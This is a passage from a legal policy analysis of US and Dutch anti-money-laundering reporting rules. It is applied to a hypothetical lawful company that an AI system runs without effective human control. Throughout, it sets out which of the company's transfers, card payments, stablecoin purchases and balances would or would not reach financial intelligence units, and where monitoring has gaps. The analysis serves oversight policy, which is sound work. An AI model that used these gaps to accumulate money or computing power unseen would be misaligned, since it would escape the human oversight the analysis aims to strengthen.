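US law also requires a bank to file a currency transaction report if a person's cash deposits or cash withdrawals total more than $10,000 in one business day, as FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains.

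FinCEN's definition for cash reports covers only the physical transfer of currency from one person to another and expressly excludes cheques and wire transfers. The test company receives $12 million and spends over $3 million in a year without triggering a cash report, because the size of its transfers is irrelevant if no cash changes hands. A restaurant could trigger one by depositing a busy weekend's cash takings.

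FinCEN may therefore hold no transaction reports on the company unless a bank or exchange files a SAR. Banks must keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more and send identifying information with each transfer, but those records do not go into FinCEN's database. So the company might not even be *recorded*, as that term is used for the test company.

FinCEN can extend cash reporting by order in particular places. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes an order, reissued in September, that requires money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. The order shows that such a power can work alongside a suspicion-based system, although the UK government decided against a similar one. Cash reporting orders would still not cover a company that uses no cash.

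### The Act's purposes and its triggers

The Bank Secrecy Act has broader aims than its reporting rules. Its *Declaration of purpose*, as published on FindLaw, says that reports should be highly useful in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and in intelligence or counterintelligence work "to protect against terrorism". The Act also aims to help trace money that comes from crime or is meant to promote crime or terrorism. Another aim is to assess the risks of money laundering, terrorist financing, tax evasion and fraud, partly to "safeguard the national security of the United States". Congress enacted this version in January 2021, according to the official text on govinfo.

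None of the SAR rule's three limbs mentions intelligence or national security. If a bank thought an AI-run company posed a danger to the country but could explain all the company's payments, those limbs would not require a report. A voluntary report might not solve the problem either, because the rule allows one, with protection from legal liability, only if the bank believes a suspicious transaction is relevant to a possible violation of some law. Concern about who or what controls lawful money does not meet that condition.

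The same gap exists when a foreign state directs the company. If the company is open about this and no sanctions apply, the payments have the same lawful source and business explanation as before. A counterintelligence service would probably want to know about them, but that does not oblige the bank to report them. The position would change if the company hid the state's role, because FinCEN's 1996 notice treats giving a bank false information as a sign that the bank should file a SAR.

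The Act's purposes have more effect once a bank has filed a report. Government officials may disclose a SAR only when necessary for official duties consistent with the Act, so its purposes help determine who may use the information. They still offer limited support for monitoring AI systems, because the intelligence purpose covers only protection against terrorism and the reference to national security concerns the assessment of financial crime risks. Even if Congress made these purposes reporting triggers as written, a lawful AI-run company might fall outside them.

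### Policy since October 2025

Policy has mostly moved towards fewer reports on activity with no clear link to crime, but the wording of the SAR rule for banks has stayed the same. The eCFR text, current to August 2026, lists no amendment after 2011.

In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators answered four questions about SARs:

- Transactions near the $10,000 cash threshold do not require a SAR merely because of their size. The bank needs some reason to suspect evasion.
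- After filing a SAR, a bank need not carry out a separate review to see whether the activity has continued. Its normal monitoring can be enough.
- A bank that chooses to follow FinCEN's guidance on continuing activity can file its next report 120 days after the first, covering the 90 days in between.
- A bank need not document a decision not to file.

The answers state that they do not change any legal requirement, so they do not narrow the third limb. They may still reduce the number of reports banks file out of caution. FinCEN (2025) quoted a senior Treasury official, John Hurley, who wanted less "noise" in the system and said the Treasury would "de-prioritize low-value activity". A bank could easily see a report on a profitable, tax-paying company with unusual management as low-value. If the bank decided not to report the company, there might be no record that anyone had considered doing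 so.

The broader proposal of April 2026 aims to "fundamentally reform" the programs that banks and ten other types of financial business must run to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing (FinCEN, 2026). The program rules it would amend are separate from the SAR rule. FinCEN's summary of the changes contrasts effectiveness in combating illicit finance with "mere technical compliance" (FinCEN, 2026). Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* notes that the proposal also distinguishes between establishing a program and maintaining it in practice.

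Three other banking regulators joined the April proposal, and the Federal Reserve published a matching one in July. According to Morrison Foerster, banks would have to consider FinCEN's priorities and concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities, while supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures. The plans were still proposals in late October. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether they would make supervision smarter or weaker.

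The April proposal would probably narrow reporting of activity not linked to crime in practice, though the duty to report it would remain. FinCEN's first list of priorities, from 2021, includes corruption, fraud, drug trafficking and terrorist financing. A bank that moved staff to these subjects would have less time to examine a lawful company whose payments were only unusual. It might instead use the greater freedom to look closely at AI-run customers, but only if it regarded them as high risk, and the proposal's stated aims do not single them out.

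Raising the reporting thresholds would narrow reporting more directly. ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes two bills in Congress that would raise the cash threshold from $10,000 to $30,000 and certain SAR minimums, including one from $5,000 to $10,000. The House version, *H.R. 1799* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), had cleared committee by March 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was also working on higher thresholds, linked to how long a bank had known the customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). The proposed $10,000 minimum would make almost no difference to the test company, whose individual transfers are at least five times that size.

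In August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN permanently ended the requirement for US companies to report their owners to it. Companies had to file those reports whether or not anyone suspected a crime, but the reports identified a company's owners, not whatever makes its decisions. FinCEN has also postponed its rule imposing SAR duties on investment advisers until January 2028, so an adviser investing the test company's surplus would not yet have a SAR duty under that rule.

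A joint statement from FinCEN and the banking regulators in September confirmed that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of their money, as long as they do not reveal a SAR. The statement does not change the rule, but it may reduce reports under the third limb by making it easier for banks to get explanations. An honest AI-run company would benefit more than one that could not explain its payments.

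FinCEN also abandoned several plans that would have collected more data on lawful transactions. In October it dropped a 2020 proposal on self-held crypto wallets and a proposed rule on services that mix users' crypto-assets to obscure their origin (Pape (2026), in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*). The wallet proposal would have required banks and exchanges to report certain transactions above $10,000 even when they did not suspect a crime. It could have covered some dealings between an exchange and the version of the test company that runs from its own wallet.

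In November FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to require records of some cross-border transfers of $250 or more. The existing $3,000 threshold remains, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). The test company's foreign transfers already exceeded that threshold. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the abandoned plans would also have applied to cryptocurrency, so the withdrawal matters more for the wallet variant.

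Two developments, by contrast, widen reporting. A law of July 2025 treats approved stablecoin issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. This gives more businesses duties under the Act, which could matter when a company has no bank, but it does not make AI control a reason to report. In June 2026, FinCEN and banking regulators asked banks to watch for fraud and other suspicious activity connected with unlawful employment, as Orrick's *FinCEN issues advisory on unlawful employment and financial system risks* (2026) describes. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Issues Advisory on Employment of Non-Work Authorized Populations* counts 18 warning signs in the advisory and says that it sets new expectations for SARs. The advisory widens reporting in practice, but only for conduct linked to suspected offences. It also shows that FinCEN can direct banks' attention to a new subject without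 changing the SAR rule.

The latest proposal, from 17 November 2026, concerns what banks must find out about their business customers. The FDIC (2026), which supervises many US banks, says the proposal would strengthen risk-based checks while giving banks more flexibility. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) lists changes to how often banks collect information about a company's owners, as well as changes related to immigration status. Better information could help a bank notice when a payment does not fit the customer. But the changes WilmerHale describes concern a company's owners, and the test company's bank already knows that the company's human director does not make the decisions.

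## What "unusual" means in the Dutch reporting system

Dutch banks report "unusual" transactions, but the word has a technical meaning in Dutch law. A transaction is unusual only if it meets an indicator on an official list. The list is annexed to the *Uitvoeringsbesluit Wwft 2018* (Staatsblad, the official gazette, 2018), a decree that implements the Wwft, the country's main law against money laundering and terrorist financing. The Netherlands, like the United Kingdom and the United States, therefore has no rule that requires banks to report whatever is out of the ordinary, and a company's transactions are not reportable merely because an AI system makes all its decisions.

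It is easy to mistake "unusual" for its everyday meaning. *Reporting unusual transactions*, a page on the government's portal for businesses, gives as examples spending or withdrawing large amounts and any other transaction "outside of a customer's normal operations", but neither is an indicator for banks. The page also lists sending money to a high-risk country, which was a fixed trigger until a decree in Staatsblad (2019) removed it.

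Strangeness does matter one step earlier, when a bank chooses which payments to examine. *Expected Transaction Profile*, from the Dutch banking association (NVB), describes the usual tools. Some monitoring rules search for known laundering patterns or for transactions that meet a fixed indicator. More advanced models group customers and flag payments that depart from the common pattern. Such a model might well flag one of the test company's payments, and an employee would then have to decide whether it meets an indicator.

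### The subjective indicator

For most flagged payments, the relevant indicator is the *subjective indicator*, which depends on the bank's own judgement. It covers a transaction that the bank has "reason to assume" (*aanleiding heeft om te veronderstellen*) may be related to money laundering or terrorist financing. The same wording applies to accountants, notaries, crypto exchanges, casinos and the other reporting entities on the list.

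The Dutch trigger therefore depends on possible crime too. In the list's predecessor, Staatsblad's *Uitvoeringsbesluit Wet ter voorkoming van witwassen en financieren van terrorisme* (2008), the subjective indicator had the heading "presumed laundering transactions". FIU-Nederland's guidance for crypto exchanges, *Providers of crypto asset services*, notes that exchanges know what is normal in their trade and relies on their judgement to spot transactions with a possible link to laundering, terrorist financing or an underlying crime. Exchanges that report under the subjective indicator should explain why they suspect laundering or terrorist financing. A report stating only that an AI system runs the customer would lack that explanation.

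Dutch criminal law, like UK law, treats property as laundered only if it comes from an earlier offence. In Dutch law that offence must be a *misdrijf*, the more serious of two classes of offence. The UK definition of criminal conduct is somewhat wider because it includes any offence. The test company's income does not come from any offence, so moving it is not laundering in either country.

In practice, reporters may apply the wording slightly more broadly than it reads. A book by FIU-Nederland (2022) on 25 years of the reporting duty describes a woman who probably meant to pay a contract killer 100,000. She did not get the money in cash, and nobody can now establish whether she paid by bank transfer instead. Money for a future murder is not the proceeds of a crime, and under the English decision in *Gillies* the intention alone would not make it criminal property. Still, the money was worrying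 because of a specific and serious crime, and the test company's bank could point to nothing comparable.

### How "reason to assume" compares with UK suspicion

The UK and Dutch standards are both low. Under *Da Silva*, an employee in the UK suspects laundering if they think there is a more than fanciful possibility of it. The Dutch indicator requires only a reason to assume that a transaction *may* be related to laundering. Engwirda (2026), in *Uw witwasonderzoek begon waarschijnlijk bij de bank*, a note from a Dutch law firm, explains that a bank need not establish that anyone is laundering money. A suspicion or an inexplicable situation can be enough, so banks may report lawful transactions too. The note's examples include a business owner who deposits €40,000 in cash from earlier takings, someone who receives a large sum after selling crypto-assets, and a large loan between relatives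 with hardly any paperwork.

The text of the indicator supports a narrower reading of "an inexplicable situation" than the literal one, which comes close to the US rule on payments that have no reasonable explanation. A missing explanation can give the bank reason to assume a link, but the link must still be to money laundering or terrorist financing. Engwirda's examples fit the narrower reading, because cash, crypto-assets and undocumented loans can all obscure where money came from.

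A payment for computing power that nobody at the company can explain is a harder case. A Dutch bank could report it as possible laundering, and the standard is so low that few would criticise the bank for doing so. But if the bank had investigated and found no reason to assume laundering or terrorist financing, it would have no duty to report under the subjective indicator. A US bank would probably still have to report the payment if it could find no reasonable explanation.

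The Dutch test applies to the transaction, whereas section 330 of the UK Act requires a suspicion about a person. The Dutch indicator is easier to apply when software gives the instructions, because the bank does not need to have a particular launderer in mind.

It is less clear how far the bank's own view settles the matter. Under section 330, reasonable grounds for suspicion are enough, whatever the employee actually thought. Coenen and Demandt (2021), in *Het kluitje en het riet*, see a difficulty in the Dutch approach. Dutch economic criminal law normally requires only that someone meant to do the act, not that they knew it was illegal. The subjective indicator, however, expressly allows for the reporting entity's own assessment, so a court must consider how the bank saw the transaction to decide whether it broke the rule. On this argument, a bank that examined the test company and honestly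 saw no link with crime would have a good defence, while one that never looked would have no assessment to rely on.

Supervisors' guidance limits that room to some extent. BFT's *Voorbeelden bij de subjectieve indicator voor het melden van ongebruikelijke transacties* gives examples for the professions BFT supervises, including notaries and accountants. It says that a reporting entity's task is to establish that a transaction is unusual, and that a transaction can be unusual even if it matches none of the examples. In an earlier version, BFT (2018) added that a match can be an important sign. A supervisor could add AI-run companies to such a list, much as FinCEN issued warning signs for unlawful employment, and would probably receive more reports. The legal test would stay the same, and each report would still need a possible link with laundering or terrorist financing.

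Banks in doubt have good reason to file. The 2018 decree puts failure to report in the highest of the three categories of fine it uses, and estimates that a report takes one hour of work and costs €37. The FIU also sends the bank an acknowledgement that helps protect it from liability. As in the UK, a cautious bank might therefore report the test company without being obliged to.

### The fixed amounts

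The other items on the list are *objective indicators*, which require a report even if the bank is sure that nothing is wrong. The amounts below are the ones FIU-Nederland gives for banks. The last row comes from a note beneath the list in the decree.

| Objective indicator | Amount | Does the test company meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging cash for another currency, or small notes for large ones | €10,000 or more | No, it uses no cash |
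| Depositing cash onto a credit card or prepaid card | €10,000 or more | No, it uses no cash |
| Using a credit card or prepaid card in connection with a transaction | €15,000 or more | Yes, once, for the €18,000 purchase |
| Making a "money transfer" | €2,000 or more | No, for the reasons given below |
| Reporting a transaction to the police or prosecutors in connection with laundering or terrorist financing | Any amount | No |

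The card indicator covers credit cards and prepaid cards, so it applies to the purchase if the company used either, which is the assumption in the table. The company also receives 9 million by card, but in payments of about €30, far below the indicator's threshold. According to FIU-Nederland, payment firms have the same triggers for cards and money transfers.

These indicators are meant to find crime, even though they do not depend on a bank's suspicions. When ministers revised the list in 2018, they lowered several cash thresholds because cash carries a high risk. Most of the indicators do not apply to a business that sells online and pays by bank transfer, however much it earns.

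Other trades have their own triggers. Until the end of 2025, dealers in goods such as cars and jewellery had to report cash payments of €20,000 or more. That trigger lapsed when a ban on large cash payments took effect. FIU-Nederland's *Verbod op contante betalingen van €3.000 of meer* (2025) describes this change and a further one due on 10 July 2027.

The exchange that sells the company its stablecoin has only one fixed reporting trigger based on an amount. Staatsblad's *Uitvoeringsbesluit MiCA en TFR* (2024) requires it to report any swap between crypto-assets and *cash* of €10,000 or more. The company pays for its €60,000 of stablecoin from a bank account, so the purchase does not meet this trigger. It would have met an earlier €15,000 trigger, which no longer applies. The new rules date from 4 February 2025, according to Staatscourant's *Mededeling implementatie wijziging Richtlijn (EU)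 2015/849* (2025).

The exchange must still monitor the customer. AFM's *Annex* (2025), guidance from the Dutch supervisor of crypto firms, says exchanges should trace the history of crypto-assets and look for links with criminal activity. Its risk factors include a recently founded business that processes large numbers of transactions, and new, incompletely tested technology. A young AI-run company could fit both. An exchange might then ask more questions about the company's customers or check its payments more often, but a higher risk rating does not by itself make a transaction unusual.

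### Whether an ordinary bank transfer is a "money transfer"

The €2,000 indicator could change the result for the test company. FIU-Nederland describes it in English as covering "a transfer of money". If that included ordinary bank transfers, the bank would have to report all 60 payments from abroad and all 12 payments for computing power, worth €6 million in total. The FIU would then have a fairly complete picture of the company's sales to its larger customers and of how much computing power it rents.

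The 2018 decree defines the Dutch term *geldtransfer* by reference to Article 4(22) of the European Payment Services Directive, whose English version calls the service *money remittance*. A provider takes money from a payer and passes on a corresponding amount without opening a payment account in the name of either the payer or the recipient. A typical example is a worker handing over cash at a shop counter for a relative abroad to collect. A transfer from the test company's bank account to a data-centre operator's account is a different service, so the indicator does not apply.

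Other parts of the decree support this reading. Its title mentions a European regulation on *geldovermakingen*, the broader word for transfers of funds, so the drafters could have used that word in the indicator but chose the narrower one. The 2018 list also required casinos to report a *girale betalingstransactie*, a non-cash payment, of €15,000 or more. The drafters could have written a similar rule for banks, but did not. Such a rule would have produced a huge number of reports, because many ordinary rent and salary payments exceed €2,000.

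The indicator also exempts an institution that leaves the settlement of a money transfer to another institution with its own reporting duty. This avoids two reports about the same remittance. The exemption does not affect the test company, because its transfers are not remittances.

### Why the Dutch divided the decision in two

A 1991 European directive required banks to tell the authorities about facts that might indicate money laundering. The Netherlands responded with a law on reporting unusual transactions, the Wet melding ongebruikelijke transacties, which took effect in 1994. The Wwft replaced it in 2008, combining it with a law on identifying customers, as NOB's *Doorlopende tekst Wwft na inwerkingtreding Implementatiewet vierde anti-witwasrichtlijn* (2018) records.

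The 1990s law created a reporting centre, the forerunner of today's FIU, to receive banks' reports and decide which were suspicious. The centre was the buffer between bank and police that FEC describes, and it also meant that the police would not receive every report a bank made.

The filter removed a large share of the reports. The centre's figures for 2004 show about 175,000 unusual transactions and about 41,000 suspicious ones. Ministers revised the indicator list in Staatscourant's *Regeling indicatoren ongebruikelijke transacties 2005* (2005) to rely less on fixed rules and more on the reporting entity's own judgement. Banks therefore did more of the searching for possible laundering, while the state still formally decided which transactions were suspicious.

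The division has mixed effects for lawful AI-controlled accumulation. Because the state makes the second decision, lawmakers can make the first trigger broad, and a fixed amount can bring in a payment that no bank employee would have thought worth reporting. But this achieves little if the reports cannot pass the state's test.

### What FIU-Nederland can do with a report

Under Article 13 of the Wwft, the FIU collects and examines reports to see whether they could help prevent or detect crime, above all money laundering, the offences behind it and terrorist financing. The FIU declares a transaction suspicious on this basis, so the declaration still concerns crime.

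Once the FIU declares a transaction suspicious, it makes it available to investigative, intelligence and security services, which each investigate according to their own priorities. A security service could therefore take an interest in one for reasons that have little to do with laundering, such as who controls the money or what they are buying. This could be important for a company run by an AI system, since a security service has a broader mandate than a financial crime investigator.

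Dutch security services can use financial reports, but the service's interest matters only after the FIU has found a possible link with crime. An analyst who concluded that the test company was lawful but outside human control, and that someone in government ought to know, could not declare its transactions suspicious on that ground alone.

### One card purchase and 8.9 million in the bank

The bank has to report the €18,000 card purchase, even if it has seen the invoice and has no concerns. The Dutch FIU therefore has a record of the company, whereas the FIUs in the UK and the US might not. But the purchase is about 0.1 per cent of the money that moves through the company's accounts in the year, and the report would give an analyst no reason to look into the rest. An analyst who did so and found a tax-paying company with matching invoices would have no reason to declare the purchase suspicious.

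The €8,922,000 left in the bank before tax does not trigger a report. No objective indicator depends on the size of a balance or how fast it grows. The subjective indicator applies to transactions, which the Wwft defines as acts, or sets of acts, by or for a client, and keeping money is hard to describe as an act. A bank could treat a year of payments in and out as one set of acts, but it would still need a reason to assume a link with money laundering or terrorist financing. An accountant preparing the annual accounts would see the accumulation more clearly than the bank would, but would have to apply the same test.

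The sixty transfers of exactly €50,000 are the most likely reason for a report under the subjective indicator. If the company produced contracts and invoices, the bank would have little reason to assume laundering. If it refused, or if the papers did not match the payments, the bank would probably have to report the transfers. The bank would then be reporting the company over possible crime, as it would a company with human managers.

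The FIU is unlikely to learn from the customer file that no human controls the company either. Under the 2018 decree, which follows the international standard, a bank must record the director if it has tried every means of finding another owner or controller without success and has no grounds for suspecting laundering or terrorist financing. If it has such grounds, it must refuse the customer or end the relationship. The test company gives its bank no such grounds, so the bank would record the director's name.

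## Why the Dutch dropped some automatic triggers, and the move to suspicion in 2027

In 2018 and 2019 Dutch banks had to report every transaction of certain customers because of where they lived or had their seat. The rule required no suspicion and set no minimum amount. The government dropped it in October 2019, and an EU regulation will remove most of the remaining objective indicators in July 2027. The episode is useful evidence about a possible trigger for AI-controlled accounts, which would also depend on who the customer is.

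### The high-risk-country indicator

The European Commission lists non-EU countries with serious weaknesses in their rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. When Dutch ministers implemented the EU's fourth anti-money-laundering directive, they added an objective indicator that covered any transaction by or for a person living in a listed country or a company established there. If one of the test company's foreign customers had been based in a listed country, the bank would have had to report that customer's transfers.

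Ministers had expected the reports to help the FIU analyse transactions involving these countries. In Staatsblad's *Besluit van 9 september 2019 tot wijziging van het Uitvoeringsbesluit Wwft 2018* (2019), they explained that banks and other reporting entities had warned of an enormous increase in reports. The banking association NVB, using calculations by several banks, put the rise at 96 per cent. Most of the extra reports would have no link with laundering or terrorist financing, and the FIU could not examine them all without neglecting more useful ones.

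The actual increase was much larger. These figures come from FIU-Nederland's *Jaaroverzicht 2019*, with the third column calculated by subtraction:

| Year | All reports | Under the high-risk-country indicator | On other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 361,015 | – | 361,015 |
| 2018 | 753,352 | 358,609 | 394,743 |
| 2019 | 2,462,973 | 1,921,737 | 541,236 |

The indicator took effect during 2018 and nearly doubled that year's total number of reports. In 2019 it produced about three and a half times as many reports as all other grounds together. The forecast may have been too low partly because it came from banks, while other kinds of business also had to report.

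By the end of 2018 it was clear that the rule needed changing, but it stayed in force until October 2019. Ministers took the change out of a larger package of financial rules because the package had to go before both houses of parliament, and waiting for it would have caused further delay. Until the change took effect, banks had to either invest in systems for a rule that was about to be dropped or break the law by not filing these reports.

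All the public responses to the consultation supported the change. One respondent, Extendum, suggested an indicator with a minimum amount. Ministers refused because they expected that this would still produce many reports and would not separate out the useful ones well enough. They relied on the subjective indicator instead. Banks must pay specific attention to high-risk countries when they monitor payments, but report only the payments that meet that indicator. An earlier draft would have made banks weigh the risk of every transaction involving those countries, but ministers removed that requirement after several respondents objected to the work involved.

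The government's advisory board on regulatory burden pointed out that the indicator was supposed to make reporting easier. A fixed trigger saves a bank the work of judging each payment, but that saving disappears if the bank has to report hundreds of thousands of them.

### How many reports an AI-control indicator would produce

An objective indicator with the same structure could cover every transaction by or for a customer that an AI system controls. It would reach the test company even if no one suspected a crime. But the company receives about 300,000 card payments a year, so it alone could generate more than half as many reports as the FIU received on all other grounds in 2019. Seven such companies would generate more reports than the high-risk-country indicator did that year. At €37 per report, the government's 2018 estimate, reporting on one such company would cost €11.1 million, nearly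 the company's whole income.

Automation would make each report much cheaper. A payment firm might also pass the card takings to the bank in daily batches, and the bank would then file only a few hundred reports. But the payment firm is also a reporting entity, and an indicator copied from the 2018 one could require it to report every sale.

An important difference between the two triggers is how many accounts they would cover at the start. Many people and companies in the listed countries already had ordinary dealings with Dutch banks when the rule began. Very few businesses in 2026 run without human decision-makers, so a narrow AI-control indicator would cover few customers at first. That number could grow quickly, since software can open businesses faster than people can move between countries. A loose definition that covered any account from which software can pay without human approval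 would cause trouble at once, because it would include trading firms and many companies that pay their suppliers automatically.

A minimum amount might work better here than it would have for high-risk countries. The test company's 72 international bank transfers are worth 6 million in total, while its card payments are about 30 each. A minimum of €50,000 would therefore cover the transfers but not the card payments. It still would not show which transfers deserved attention, which was the ministers' objection in 2019.

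It would be better for the bank to file one report per customer when it learns that an AI system is in control, and to update that report each year with the customer's income, balance and spending on computing power. Accumulation happens over many payments, so an annual summary would show it more clearly than 300,000 separate reports. The Wwft defines a transaction to include a set of acts, which might cover such a summary, but lawmakers would probably need to provide for it expressly.

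### Whether banks could apply it

A bank could apply the country indicator by comparing a customer's address with a published list. No similar list or official document shows which companies an AI controls. The test company's bank knows about the AI's control only because the director disclosed it. Another director might approve every AI proposal unread, sincerely believe they were in charge, and so have nothing to disclose.

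The definition of lawful AI-controlled accumulation depends on *effective* human control, which is a matter of judgement. An indicator that used those words would be called objective but would still require judgement. Banks would have to investigate every heavily automated customer or risk breaking the law by missing a case they should have reported.

Lawmakers could make the trigger workable by tying it to the customer's own declaration. The bank would ask whether a person reviews the company's decisions and report the company if it said no. This would mostly catch companies that answer honestly, but a bank that discovered a false answer would have a reason to suspect something worse.

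New ownership rules will help only a little. From July 2027, a company that cannot identify any beneficial owner must keep a statement saying so and record its senior managers, according to Internetconsultatie.nl's *Implementatiewet ter voorkoming van witwassen en terrorismefinanciering*, the explanatory memorandum to a draft Dutch bill. A company with thousands of small shareholders might keep the same statement as one run by an AI system.

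### What the FIU would look for

Criminals can launder money more easily through countries with weak controls, but most reports on those countries concerned nothing criminal. AI control is less closely connected with laundering, and reports on lawful AI-run companies would by definition concern no offence. If AI control were an indicator, the Dutch FIU would therefore record the test company's payments but have no ground for passing them on.

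The ministers' main objection of 2019 is thus even stronger for AI control if the purpose is to find criminals. It is much weaker if the state wants to know how much money and computing power AI systems hold outside human control, because a report with no link to crime could then be what the state needs. But the FIU would need another legal task, and some other body would need the authority to act on what the FIU found. The failure of the country indicator is a good argument against sending every transaction to an FIU that looks only for crime, but not against a yearly report to a body with a wider mandate.

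### The end of the €15,000 crypto indicator

The Netherlands also dropped crypto exchanges' automatic trigger for transactions of €15,000 or more. It did so in February 2025, when it adapted its rules to the EU's regulation on crypto-asset markets (MiCA).

Reports from crypto exchange services fell by 44 per cent in 2025. The end of the indicator probably caused part of the fall, because exchanges no longer had to report large transactions they considered harmless. The total alone does not show how large that part was, because trading volumes and the number of exchanges also affect the number of reports.

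The change matters most for the version of the test company with no bank, which runs from its own wallet. An exchange may be the only reporting entity it deals with, and the indicator could have put a large purchase or sale on record even if no one suspected a crime.

### Article 69: reporting suspicions from July 2027

On 10 July 2027 the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will replace the Dutch trigger with a European one. Article 69 requires a business to report, whatever the amount, when it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that funds or activities are the proceeds of criminal activity, or are related to terrorist financing or criminal activity (Official Journal of the European Union, *Article 69 Reporting of suspicions*, 2024).

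Dutch banks will therefore report suspicious transactions instead of "unusual" ones. In the 1990s lawmakers avoided the word "suspicious" partly to make the duty as objective as possible, as FEC explains, and partly so that banks would not have to call their clients criminals. The memorandum to the new bill addresses the second concern by distinguishing the term from suspicion in criminal procedure.

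The new standard is probably somewhat stricter than the present "reason to assume". Officials at the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid expected, in the 2024 memo for supervisors *Meldsystematiek (OT's/VT's)*, that some transactions now reported under the subjective indicator would no longer qualify. How many will depend on how authorities and courts interpret "suspects". If they set the threshold as low as the English courts did in *Da Silva*, the practical difference could be small.

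Article 69 is wider in other respects. It covers *funds*, not only transactions, so a bank could report the 8.9 million in the test company's account if it suspected that the money came from crime. The words "related to" criminal activity also seem to cover lawful money that someone intends to spend on a crime, which UK law on criminal property does not cover, as *Gillies* shows. Neither extension covers the test company, because both still require a suspected crime.

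A suspicion must rest on the circumstances the bank knows about. Article 69 mentions:

- the characteristics of the customer and the parties it deals with
- the size, nature, methods and patterns of the activity, and links between transactions
- the origin, destination or use of the money
- whether the activity fits what the bank has learned about the customer, including its risk profile

Several of these could draw attention to the test company. Control by an AI system is a characteristic of the customer, sixty identical transfers form a pattern, and renting computing power is a use of money. These facts may lead a bank to suspect crime, but if it considers them all and suspects nothing, it has no duty to report. A US bank might have to report a payment it could not explain, whereas Article 69 has no separate trigger for unexplained activity.

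The duty also covers attempted transactions and "suspicions arising from the inability to conduct customer due diligence". On the most natural reading, a bank must report a failed check only if the failure makes it suspect crime. The test company passes its checks because its director exists and answers truthfully. An AI system that applied for an account with no company or person behind it would fail them. The bank might well suspect, wrongly, that a criminal was hiding behind the application.

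The FIU can also ask for information, including transaction records. A bank must normally answer within five working days, and in urgent cases the FIU can demand an answer in less than 24 hours. Article 69 does not limit this power to customers whom someone has already reported, so in principle the FIU could request the test company's records on its own initiative. It would need a reason connected with its work on crime.

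A report under the new rules could interrupt the company's business. A bank must hold back any transaction that may be connected with criminal proceeds or terrorist financing until it has filed a report and followed any instructions from the FIU. Under the accompanying directive, the FIU will be able to suspend a transaction for up to ten working days and an account for up to five. The directive allows longer periods only where national law gives the FIU itself the power to trace, seize, freeze or confiscate criminal assets. The Dutch FIU has no such powers, so the government is not using that option, according to Internetconsultatie.nl. The government also thinks suspensions should be very short because their effects are so serious.

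### What will remain of the objective indicators

The Dutch bill repeals the Wwft, and the decree with the indicator list will lapse with it. The EU regulation itself will require two kinds of threshold report. One covers non-commercial purchases of cars costing at least €250,000 and of boats or aircraft costing at least €7.5 million. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) explains that both the sellers and the banks involved must report these sales because owners can easily move such goods across borders. The other covers cash payments or deposits at banks above the national limit for cash payments, which the Dutch bill sets at €3,000.

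The test company buys no vehicles and uses no cash. A Dutch bank must currently report its €18,000 card purchase, but won't have to after the reform. The Dutch FIU may then have no report on the company unless someone suspects a crime. The reform will therefore reduce the already slight reach of Dutch law over lawful AI-controlled accumulation.

Member states cannot restore the old indicators. The regulation sets a maximum as well as a minimum, so a country may add rules against money laundering only where the regulation permits it. Officials at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security concluded that this rules out national objective indicators. A bank may still choose an amount above which it looks into a payment, but exceeding that amount will not be enough for a report under Article 69. By the same reasoning, the Netherlands could not add an indicator for AI-controlled accounts to its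 anti-money-laundering law.

Governments may also extend the rules to other types of business if they can justify it, which might let them include data-centre operators. Those operators would see purchases of computing power directly, but would have to report them only if they suspected crime. The Dutch government has no plans to do this. Member states can also require more thorough customer checks where risks are higher, as the Netherlands intends to do for companies that provide trust services. Such checks could help a bank discover who or what makes a customer's decisions, but they would not create a new reason to report.

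A country could instead make it a crime to let an AI system run a company without effective human control. If the offence were serious enough to count as criminal activity under EU law, banks would have to report suspected proceeds. The test company's accumulation would then no longer be lawful, so the existing trigger would cover it without being changed. A country could also pass a separate reporting law for a purpose other than preventing money laundering, such as national security. The officials' memo does not address such a law, which would need its own legal basis for collecting data on lawful customers.

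The European Commission has more freedom. It can require systematic reporting of transactions involving countries that it considers high-risk or a serious threat to the EU's financial system, according to Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Anti Money Laundering Regulation en Wet ter voorkoming van witwassen* (2026). The Commission could therefore bring back a version of the indicator that the Dutch abandoned. This power concerns countries, so it would not reach the original test company. It might reach the variant directed by a foreign state, if the Commission had listed that state and the measure covered companies that the state directs.

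### The Dutch bill and the European guidelines

The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, announced its advice on the bill on 17 August 2026 (Drimble, *Advies wetsvoorstel ter voorkoming en bestrijding witwassen en financiering terrorisme*, 2026). Earlier that year, members of the liberal party VVD had asked the minister when parliament could expect the bill, according to a record of the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026). On 3 December the government opened a consultation on an amending decree in the same field (Drimble, *Wijzigingsbesluit ter voorkoming van witwasse en terrorismefinanciering*, 2026). Article 69 will apply from 10 July 2027 even if the Dutch bill is late, because it is part of an EU regulation, which takes effect without national legislation.

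Current policy also makes a broad new trigger unlikely. In a letter to parliament on 2 December, reproduced in 1848.nl's *Voortgang antiwitwasaanpak* (2026), ministers said they aimed to reduce the burden on citizens and businesses and raise barriers for criminals. Automatic reports on lawful companies would add to that burden and do little to hinder criminals.

The new EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) must issue guidelines on indicators of suspicious activity by 10 July 2027, the day the duty begins, so banks could have no time to adjust their systems. The Dutch FIU and central bank are pressing AMLA for clear guidelines in good time, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication site.

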